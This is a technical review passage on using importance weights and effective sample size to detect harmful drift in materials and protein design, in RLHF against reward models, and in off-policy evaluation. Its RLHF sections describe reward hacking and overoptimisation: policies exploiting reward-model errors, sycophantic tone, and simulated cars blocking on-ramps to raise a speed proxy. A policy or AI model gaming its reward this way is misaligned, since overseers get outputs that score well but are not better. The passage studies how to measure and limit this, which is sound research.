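Brookes and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search for brighter fluorescent proteins. They fitted a model to real measurements and treated its output as the true brightness, then trained predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. Of the eight search methods, the three that did not use the training distribution all found sequences with high predicted but low true brightness. Two of the three kinds of predictor were ensembles, which average several neural networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, so these uncertainty estimates were evidently not enough to keep a search from finding such sequences. Adaptive sampling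 reached the highest true brightness.

Even this cautious method leaves few effective records if the goal is ambitious. Suppose success means beating all n existing records. A fresh draw from the training distribution does that with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). As shown earlier, the ESS fraction equals the probability of success when a predictor gives only probabilities of 0 or 1, so an accurate predictor of this kind would leave an ESS of about 1, however large the database. An ESS of 100 corresponds to a threshold near the hundredth-best record, and about one proposal in a hundred would then beat the best record. Stopping this kind of search at a fixed ESS therefore also limits how ambitious its goal can be.

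### Autofocusing

Adaptive sampling restrains the search, whereas autofocusing refits the predictor to reweighted records after each round. Fannjiang and Listgarten treat design as a game between two players. One adjusts the search distribution to raise the predicted chance of success, and the other adjusts the predictor to reduce the oracle gap between predicted and true chances of success. If the gap is 0.05, the average true chance of success is within 0.05 of the average predicted chance.

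The laboratory cannot measure the gap without testing the proposals, so Fannjiang and Listgarten minimise an upper bound on it. For each material, they take the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of outcomes, averaging the log ratio over the true distribution. If this divergence averages at most ε over the proposals, the gap is at most √(ε/2). For example, an average of 0.02 nats limits the gap to 0.1.

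The predictor that minimises this average is the one that gives the highest average log-probability to true outcomes over the proposals. Importance weights allow the laboratory to estimate that average from its old records, so each refit maximises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · log(predicted probability of the measured outcome yᵢ).

When the predictor is refitted with importance weights, the effective sample size falls as the search moves away from the training data. A fully reweighted predictor removes much of the bias that a fixed one may have where the optimiser is now working, but its predictions are noisier because it depends on fewer records than the fixed predictor, which uses them all.

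Flattening is a compromise that raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps the original weights, and an α of 0 gives every record equal weight. If a normal distribution shifts by m standard deviations without changing width, the flattened weights correspond exactly to a shift of αm. With α = 0.2, a search that has moved 3 standard deviations retrains its predictor as if it had moved 0.6, and the ESS fraction rises from 0.012% to 70%. As with truncation, anyone who wants to measure drift should compute the ESS before flattening.

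A one-dimensional test shows how weight variance can do harm. Fannjiang and Listgarten centred the training data on 3 and put the best possible design at 7. They varied the spread of the data and the noise in the measurements, running 50 trials in each setting. Autofocusing helped on average in every setting but made a few individual trials worse. In some of those trials, where the data were narrowly spread and noise-free, they traced the loss to high variance in the importance weights, which had inflated the predictor's estimated uncertainty.

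### The superconductor experiment

For a more realistic test, Fannjiang and Listgarten used 21,263 measured superconductors. Nobody could measure every material an algorithm might propose, so they fitted boosted decision trees to the whole dataset and treated the output as the true critical temperature. They then fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 80% of materials with the lowest values and drew 17,015 simulated training points from it, each with 60 features. The predictor was an ensemble of three neural networks.

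They ran six search methods, each with and without autofocusing, for ten trials. In each run they picked the round with the most promising predictions, took the 20% of its candidates that the predictor rated highest, and looked up their true temperatures. The medians below are for those candidates, and the predictor's root-mean-square error is for all candidates in the round.

| Search method | Median, fixed predictor | Median, α = 0.2 | Median, α = 1 | Error, fixed predictor | Error, α = 0.2 |
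|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 73.2 K | 17.2 K | 12.9 K |
| Design by adaptive sampling (no p/q factor) | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 69.4 K | 29.6 K | 24.5 K |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 68.5 K | 7.4 K | 12.7 K |
| Feedback (reuses good earlier candidates) | 49.2 K | 64.2 K | 63.4 K | 17.5 K | 11.1 K |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 K | 67.0 K | 59.5 K | 148 K | 29.4 K |
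| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | 42.1 K | 50.2 K | 45.1 K | 27,493 K | 9,500 K |

Autofocusing with flattened weights raised the median for every method. For conditioning by adaptive sampling, the share of top candidates that beat the best training label rose from 0.11% to 3.78%.

The last two methods in the table maximise the predicted chance of beating the best known material, and that chance depends on the predictor's uncertainty estimate. When the predictor was fixed, these methods had by far the largest errors, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimate did little to keep them in regions where its predictions were accurate.

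Reward-weighted regression is the only method whose predictor became less accurate with autofocusing. Its error rose from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin. The lower figure is about the same as the predictor's error on fresh training data, which suggests that the search had barely moved from the training data without autofocusing. With autofocusing, the search found much better materials despite the larger error. A laboratory that stopped it as soon as the error rose could have missed most of a 28-kelvin improvement.

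Fannjiang and Listgarten suggested stopping the search or skipping a refit when the ESS is too small, but they did not test this rule. They also do not report the ESS values a reader would need to work out when it would have applied in these runs. They recommend further study of the ESS for search methods that lack a built-in restraint.

The nearest evidence is the comparison between α = 0.2 and α = 1, which leaves the weights unflattened. Without flattening, the median fell for all six methods. It fell by 0.8 kelvin for the feedback method and 3.2 for conditioning by adaptive sampling, which both restrain the search, and by 5 to 10 kelvin for design by adaptive sampling, the cross-entropy method and CMA-ES, which do not. For CMA-ES, the remaining gain over a fixed predictor was no longer statistically significant, and Fannjiang and Listgarten think the method probably moved far enough from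 the training data to make the weights highly variable. Reward-weighted regression also lacks this restraint, but it lost only 2.9 kelvin. The pattern fits the idea that high weight variance makes refitting less effective, though six methods are too few to establish it.

The ESS in these runs may have been very low. If a search stays centred on the training data but narrows by 30% in each of 60 independent directions, the population ESS for 17,015 records is about 2. Flattening the weights with α = 0.2 raises it to about 6,900. If the real searches narrowed this much, refitting with α = 1 helped most methods even though the ESS was below any ordinary threshold.

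The simulation favoured importance weights because both distributions were normal with known formulas. The tree model used as the truth had an error of about 9.5 kelvin on held-out materials, and its predictions level off outside the range of its data. The search could choose all 60 feature values freely, although not every combination matches a compound that could be made. A real laboratory might therefore have more failures than these results suggest.

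### A classifier score for virus proteins

In *Beyond the training set* (2023), Damani, Brookes and colleagues tested proposals from every stage of a search in the laboratory. They worked at Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on the protein shell of the adeno-associated virus (AAV), which can carry genes into cells. A useful variant has to assemble and enclose its genetic material (packaging), then deliver that material to cells (transduction).

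Damani and colleagues trained one neural network to predict packaging and another to predict transduction. A genetic algorithm then ran for 15 rounds from each of nine starting sequences, looking for sequences with high predicted transduction and keeping only those predicted to package. The team measured about 5,000 of the resulting designs, including early ones that a company seeking only the best product would have had no reason to test.

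The designs' predicted performance improved steadily, but the transduction model's error, which had been low on held-out training data, rose sharply over the rounds. By the later rounds most designs did not package, although the packaging model had predicted that all of them would.

To measure the drift, Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original training sequences from the designs. They scored each sequence by the classifier's odds that it was a design, which estimate its importance weight. This score applies to each design separately, whereas the ESS summarises a whole batch.

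The logarithm of the classifier score rose steadily over the rounds, as did the prediction error. Damani and colleagues found that the score tracked the drift better than disagreement within an ensemble of predictors did, and was better at separating the designs that packaged from those that did not. They show these relationships in plots but give no correlation coefficient, so it is difficult to say how much of the error the score explains.

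Some of this agreement is expected. The classifier learned from designs in every round, and later designs usually lie further from the training data. Any quantity that rises from round to round, even the round number, would appear to track the error. Comparing designs within the same round would be a harder test.

The score also helped in choosing designs. Damani and colleagues discarded every design with a score above a cutoff, chose the 100 with the highest predicted transduction from the rest, and compared the best of these with the best of all the measured designs. Filtering by the classifier score consistently left a smaller gap than filtering by ensemble disagreement, and at some cutoffs there was no gap. When the cutoff was too loose, failed designs displaced good ones from the 100.

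They also looked at distance from the original protein in a simulation. The goal was to find a sequence that, according to a structure-prediction model, would fold into the shape of a small protein with 20 amino acids. Among designs with the same number of mutations, the predictor still became less accurate as the number of search steps increased, so counting mutations misses some of the harm from optimisation. Filtering by the classifier score again gave better selections than filtering by ensemble disagreement.

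Damani and colleagues point out that the predictor's error at a given sequence should depend on how rare the sequence is in the training data, 1/p(x), and not on how often the search produces it, q(x). The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore not quite the right score in principle, but they use it because a classifier can estimate it easily. They argue that differences in p(x) usually dominate the ratio when the search is far from the data and spread widely.

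That argument fails once the search has converged. Suppose the training distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the designs have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1. A design at 3.1 is further from the data than one at 3, so its 1/p(x) is 36% higher, but its score is 18% lower because the search produces it less often. The score still shows that the batch as a whole is far from the data, but it ranks these two designs in the wrong order.

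### Weights inside confidence sets

The weights alone cannot show whether drift is harmful. Conformal prediction combines them with the predictor's errors to give each design a confidence set, a range of values that contains the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

A simple version uses records held back from training. Without drift, the laboratory finds the error that 90% of these records stay below, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. With drift, it weights each error by the record's importance weight. It also includes the new design with its own weight, and treats its error as infinite because it is unknown.

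If the new design has more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% limit is infinite and the method cannot rule out any value. With 10,000 held-back records whose weights average 1, this happens once the design's weight exceeds about 1,100. As in the previous section, the outcome depends on how large the proposals' weights are compared with the number of records.

This version assumes that the held-back records did not influence the search. A laboratory with only a hundred records may need all of them to train the predictor, which then determines where the search goes. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. For each record, their method computes the search distribution that would have resulted if the new design had replaced that record in the training data. It repeats this, recalculating the weights, for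 every value the new design might have. For some common kinds of predictor, this requires only n + 1 model fits for n records.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested a method for building confidence sets on 8,192 fluorescent proteins, which cover every combination of two variants at 13 positions and all have measured brightness. They trained predictors on 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins and sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. They aimed for 90% of the confidence sets to contain the measured value. For blue fluorescence the share was at most 92.4%, so the sets were not much wider than necessary.

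The sets became wider as λ increased and narrower with more training data. With 96 records and λ at 4 or 6, many sets covered the dataset's entire range of brightness, so they gave no useful information about the design. A low ESS may explain this. If the predictions were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a λ of 6 would give an ESS fraction of about 4% at any sample size, or about 4 effective records out of 96 and 15 out of 384.

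For red fluorescence, the average predicted brightness kept rising as λ rose, which on its own would suggest raising λ further. Above λ = 2, however, the sets widened so quickly that fewer designs had a lower limit above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. For blue fluorescence, the number of such designs was still rising at λ = 6.

A larger test used millions of AAV sequences with measured packaging. Chemists had made the original library by a known random procedure, as is common in protein engineering, so p(x) was known exactly. Almost no designs had infinite confidence sets up to λ = 4, but the share then rose and exceeded 17% at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues concluded that the search had moved too far at that point and that a λ of 4 or 5 was a reasonable compromise. This is close to using the weights as a stopping rule, although it counts infinite sets rather than using the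 ESS.

### Choosing among design algorithms

A laboratory usually has to choose between several search algorithms and settings, and cares more about the whole batch of designs than about any one design. The method in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) lets the user set a success criterion for the batch, such as one concerning at least ten percent of the designs' outcomes. It then returns the algorithms predicted to meet the criterion, or none.

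It builds on prediction-powered inference, which averages the predictions for many new inputs and then corrects that average using the prediction errors on measured inputs. If the search has drifted, the correction needs importance weights. In the two-family example from the first section, the laboratory would predict the average critical temperature of its proposals and then subtract the weighted average of the signed errors on its old records. The ESS determines how precise that correction is. When the ESS is low, one would expect the method to reject even some good algorithms, because the records do not provide enough evidence that those algorithms meet the criterion.

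Fannjiang and Park's method guarantees with high probability that every algorithm it returns is successful, but only if the importance weights are known. The researchers also demonstrated it with estimated weights in simulated protein and RNA design. The guarantee does not cover estimated weights, so it does not apply to a materials laboratory that has to infer p(x) from its old records.

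## What do they show when a language model is optimised against a reward model?

When developers train a language model against a reward model, chi-squared divergence can reveal a rare but extreme change in the model's answers that barely affects KL divergence. In several experiments, training with a chi-squared penalty also gave slightly better results than a KL penalty. However, no published study appears to have tested whether the ESS or the variance of the weights can show when further training starts to make the answers worse.

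### Overoptimisation

Developers usually begin with a language model that they have trained to imitate good answers. This initial policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, people pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

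σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A score difference of 2 means an 88% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise its average score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the training distribution is the initial policy's answers, and the search distribution is the current policy's answers.

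As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. The predicted reward keeps rising, but beyond some point the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

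Measuring this decline at every step with human judgements is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold model's score.

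They measured drift by KL divergence, which rises steadily during reinforcement learning and has a simple formula for best-of-n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

d · (α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1). After fitting the first curve to values of n up to 1,000 (6 nats), Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

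Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that with such noise, true quality would always rise with the predicted score, only more slowly, as in the earlier table, where a search gained 8 kelvin for every 10 predicted. The errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as growing larger farther from the data.

### What KL divergence can and cannot locate

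KL divergence worked well as a gauge within one method, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. The same form of curve fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this form had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

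The KL that is safe has to be measured separately for each reward model. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, but β did, which moves the peak. A KL of 10 nats can therefore be safe with one reward model and too far with another. The ESS has the same limitation, because the weights contain no information about the reward model's accuracy.

KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, and its answers reached a higher peak in quality. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that raise KL but are unrelated to reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

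The ESS would probably make this comparison worse. Suppose quality peaks at 3 nats under best-of-n and at 10 nats under reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning shifts a normal distribution of rewards, as in the ideal case described earlier. The ESS fraction would then be about 4% at the best-of-n peak and two in a billion at the reinforcement learning peak.

Unlike KL, the ESS, expressed as a count, rises with the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, so the count at least changes in the right direction. They could not find a clean formula for the effect, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

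### One answer in a hundred

Suppose training leaves 99% of a policy's answers distributed as before and moves the other 1% to a kind of answer that the initial policy wrote with probability ε. Those answers have a weight of 0.01/ε, and the two divergences are

KL = 0.01 · ln(0.01/ε) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/(1 − ε)),

chi-squared = 0.01²/ε + 0.99²/(1 − ε) − 1.

| How often the initial policy wrote such answers | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | ESS fraction |
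|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 100 million | 0.000001% |

The second row is the case from the earlier section on divergences. From that row on, making the answers a thousand times rarer adds only 0.07 nats to the KL but multiplies chi-squared by a thousand.

If the reward model scores the one-in-a-billion answers 100 points above the rest, the move raises the average score by 1 point. The usual KL penalty, with a coefficient of 1, subtracts only 0.15 points, so the move increases the training objective overall.

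The damage to average quality may still be small. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the answers can lower the average by at most 0.01. The change matters more when a single bad answer can do serious harm, or when the rising score hides that the other 99% of answers have not improved.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this argument to an extreme case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the catastrophic case, a policy has an arbitrarily high predicted reward, but its true quality is no better than the initial policy's. The paper proves that such policies can exist at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

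For example, suppose the chance that the initial policy's score exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Its average score is then 1.5. A new policy raises the chance of exceeding some high threshold t to 1/t and otherwise keeps the same proportions. This doubles the average score to about 3, whichever high threshold it uses:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
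|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while chi-squared grows. Chi-squared could not shrink to zero here, because a policy can change the average score by at most the scores' standard deviation under the initial policy times the square root of chi-squared. The scores have a variance of 0.75 under the initial policy, so any policy that raises their average by 1.5 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 3.

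That protection depends on the scores having a finite variance. If the chance of exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, the scores would have a finite average but infinite variance. The same manoeuvre would then give a chi-squared divergence of about 0.01 at t = 10,000, and chi-squared too would shrink towards zero as t increased.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from the chat model Llama 7B. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03. A KL penalty would easily deter that exploit. But some exploits have little effect on a policy's overall KL,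 and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a sycophantic tone as an example.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. They doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

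They also analyse an optimiser that keeps only answers above a score threshold. If it keeps one answer in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the ESS fraction is 0.1%, however the errors are distributed. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the kept answers falls back to its initial level if the errors have a much heavier tail than quality does, and grows without limit if the errors have a very light tail. Both measures show how severe the selection is, but not which of these outcomes to expect.

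### A bound on reward hacking

Relating the weights to true quality requires some information about the reward model's errors. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation, r, between the predicted and the true reward. It defines a reward function as a proxy if r is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the initial language model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes reward functions that were unrelated to the goal from the start. The base policy is a natural threshold for failure because the developer could have kept it.

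Their bound takes only a few steps to derive. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimisation cannot raise the average remainder by more than √((1 − r²) · chi-squared), so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared) ].

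Since chi-squared is one over the ESS fraction, minus 1, the bound also gives a minimum ESS fraction. For a proxy gain of g standard deviations, it guarantees an improvement as long as

ESS fraction > (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + g²).

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the policy shifts a normal distribution of proxy rewards up by 1 standard deviation, the effective sample size is 37% of the actual sample size. This is above the 26% needed to guarantee a gain, and the true reward must have risen by at least 0.27 standard deviations. At a shift of 2 standard deviations, the effective sample size is only 1.8% of the actual size, below the 8% needed, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain at that point would still be 1.6 standard deviations and rising. The guarantee can therefore end long before the true reward starts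 to fall.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice for a language model that has drifted far. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, chi-squared is at least 22,000, and with r = 0.8 the proxy reward would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The same inequality also has theoretical uses, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) builds on it to analyse how well RLHF generalises.

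### Experiments with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy reward minus a coefficient times the square root of chi-squared. They tested it in five settings where optimising the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. The other settings were pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes, a robot that waters tomatoes in a simple grid world, and RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy.

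These are the median true rewards over five runs, each at the best coefficient for that penalty:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
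| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Chi-squared does best in every row, but the gap is large only in the grid world. For the language model, the gap is 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients, which is useful to a developer who cannot see the true reward and so cannot pick the best coefficient.

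In the first four rows, the penalties compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action in it. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the usual RLHF approach, which compares only the choice of action in each situation. With that approach, neither divergence produced an insulin policy better than the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the original at every step, yet patients end up at very different glucose levels. Here the choice of distributions to compare mattered much more than the choice of divergence. The token ratio described earlier also fails to measure changes in the situations a policy reaches. A chatbot that gives one whole answer to each prompt avoids the problem, because the answer counts as a single action.

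Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* why the penalties act so differently on rare answers. Under a KL penalty alone, the best policy's importance weights grow exponentially with reward. An answer becomes 10,000 times as likely as before if its reward is higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same by only 9.2 times the penalty coefficient. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO to penalise a mixture of chi-squared and KL. With this mixed penalty, the same increase in probability requires a reward gap of about 10,000 times the coefficient.

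The guarantee uses a coverage coefficient, the average weight of a policy's own answers, which equals the second moment ρ. It holds if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, rewards are bounded, the compared answers came from the initial policy, and the set of policies the method searches meets certain conditions. The number of comparisons needed to match a good policy then grows with that policy's own ρ. For a method without this protection, it typically grows with the largest ρ of any policy in the set. If the good policy has a ρ of 10 and another policy in the set has a ρ of a million, the unprotected method typically needs far more comparisons.

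Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this guarantee for preferences that no single score can describe, such as those of a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They compared their method with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, but Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the same idea to selection among several answers. For any coverage level C of at least 16, the worst-case shortfall mentioned earlier, compared with some policy whose ρ is at most C, is at least

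¼ · √C · (root-mean-square error of the reward model on the initial policy's answers).

If the error is 0.1 and C is 25 (an ESS fraction of 4%), the shortfall is at least 0.125. Best-of-n can match the best achievable guarantee if n is well chosen and the good policy's largest weight is limited, but limiting only its average weight is not enough. The paper also proves that best-of-n can get worse once n is too large.

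Inference-time pessimism, the proposed alternative to best-of-n, samples from the policy that maximises predicted reward minus a chi-squared penalty. That policy's weights are zero up to a cutoff reward and rise linearly above it. Because rewards are bounded, the weights are too, and beyond a certain number of candidates, adding more makes no difference. Under best-of-n, the largest weight is n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism did not fall.

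*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports that a mixture of chi-squared and KL came closer to the best achievable result than KL alone, but so did a penalty that sums the KL divergences in both directions. The extra term in that second penalty penalises a policy for abandoning answers it used to give and hardly reacts to large weights. Some of the advantage over plain KL may therefore have nothing to do with controlling the variance of the weights.

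### Reweighting the reward model

Developers can update the reward model as the policy changes, much as autofocusing does for materials, instead of restraining the policy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) train the policy for a while, refit the reward model to the original comparisons with importance weights, and continue training against the new reward model. The method needs no new answers or human judgements.

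Each comparison involves two answers, so its weight is the product of their weights. This makes the ESS fraction much lower for pairs than for single answers. If it is 10% for single answers to a prompt, it is 1% for pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the refitted model that grows in proportion to the largest weight, W. One of its two terms is W · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / N) times the largest possible loss, where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With the 278,496 comparisons used in their experiments and a δ of 0.05, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss once W passes 194, which happens when the policy has made both answers in some pair 14 times as likely.

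Real weights go far beyond that, so the researchers flattened them. They first replaced each weight w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which cannot exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001, which makes the largest possible weight 1.002. A pair that the current policy is e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.96. With weights this close to equal, the refit uses nearly all the data but hardly follows the policy.

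The method nevertheless gave better policies. On summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% with two refits, according to a gold reward model. The gain was similar, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano was used both to label the training data and to judge the results. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 percentage points.

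A further experiment suggests that most of the gain came from a change to the KL penalty. At each refit of the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single run, ordinary training scored 59.6%, and changing the penalty without refitting the reward model scored 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. The refits therefore added about 1 to 4 points, while results for the full method varied by 2 or 3 points between repeated runs. Refitting with equal weights would better isolate the weights' contribution.

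Weaker flattening did not clearly help or hurt. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network, where Ackermann and colleagues left the weights unflattened. Ordinary training stalled, while training with refits came close to the best possible policy. They do not report the ESS or the variance of the weights for any of these experiments.

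### Penalising drift and monitoring it

A penalty changes which policy the optimiser finds, while a monitor has to indicate when a policy has gone too far, so a quantity can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence closely tracked the rise and fall of the gold score, but adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Chi-squared divergence has done well as a penalty but has not been tested as a monitor. A chi-squared penalty keeps the divergence low by design, so a low value during such training is weak evidence that quality is still improving.

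No 2026 study appears to compare the ESS or weight variance with KL as a predictor of when true quality starts to fall. Huang, Zhang and colleagues monitor the ESS while a language model trains, but to detect stale samples, not exploitation of a reward model. The nearest work is *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which uses stored answers to estimate how well best-of-n would perform. On 3,973 GSM8K problems, the ESS fell to about 25 at n = 256 and about 10 at n = 512. Adding 512 to the options for n roughly doubled the remaining harm when n was chosen using one estimator, but made almost no difference with another. These results concern the precision of estimates, which the ESS was originally meant to measure.

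Best-of-n cannot show which measure better predicts when the gold score will peak. With continuous scores, KL, chi-squared and the ESS fraction all depend on n alone, so they put every setting in the same order and none can predict the peak better than n does. A fair test would need to use several optimisers and reward models, and record each measure when the gold score peaks. The better monitor would be the measure whose value at the peak varied least across them.

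ESS is also hard to use as a warning sign in long training runs. Ackermann and colleagues plot policies at KL divergences of tens of nats, where the ESS fraction is practically zero. Such a run would cross any ordinary threshold near its start, perhaps long before quality peaked. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found the importance weights of whole answers unusable even between a model's first attempts at competition mathematics problems and its second attempts after feedback.

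Some researchers now look for warning signs inside the models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* shows that a policy's hidden states (its internal numerical representations of the text) differed clearly between eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes stress tests that change a policy's answers in controlled ways during training to see whether the reward model responds to irrelevant features. Unlike importance weights, these tests check directly for errors in the reward model.

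## What do they show when a new policy is chosen and judged from old records?

When people judge a new policy from old records, the ESS shows how many of those records resemble what the policy would do. In one study of intensive care, a ranking of treatment policies depended on 25 patients out of 3,855. But the ESS can stay high when a policy has merely learned to avoid the records with bad outcomes, and such a policy can look excellent without being any better.

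### Reweighting a sequence of decisions

A hospital cannot safely test an unproven treatment policy on its patients. Off-policy evaluation instead uses the records of patients treated under the old policy to estimate how well the new one would have done. Each record is one patient's whole history, including the patient's state and treatment at each step and the final outcome. The record's importance weight is the probability of that history under the new policy divided by the probability of the same history under the old one.

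The probability of a history depends on how likely the policy was to choose each treatment and how likely the patient was to respond as recorded. The response to a given treatment is the same whichever policy chose it, so those factors cancel. For a history with states s₁, s₂, … and treatments a₁, a₂, …, the weight is

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses treatment a in state s. The hospital does not need a model of the disease, but it has to multiply one ratio for every decision.

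Suppose the old policy tossed a coin between two treatments at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks the same treatment in a given state. Each old decision that matches the new policy's choice multiplies the history's weight by 2, and any mismatch makes the weight zero. Only about 1 history in 1,024 matches at all ten steps, and its weight is 1,024. Of 10,000 histories, about 10 have a nonzero weight. Token ratios multiply in the same way over a long answer.

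The ESS fraction falls more slowly when the two policies are similar. If doctors already choose the new policy's treatment 90% of the time, the fraction is 35% after 10 steps and 12% after 20. It also depends on the length of each time step, which *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines. Two-hour steps give twice as many ratios to multiply as four-hour steps over the same period.

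When rewards arrive during treatment, the hospital can weight each one by the decisions made up to that point and ignore later decisions. This per-decision weighting discards less data, but it helps little when the only outcome is whether the patient survived.

### Sepsis treatment in intensive care

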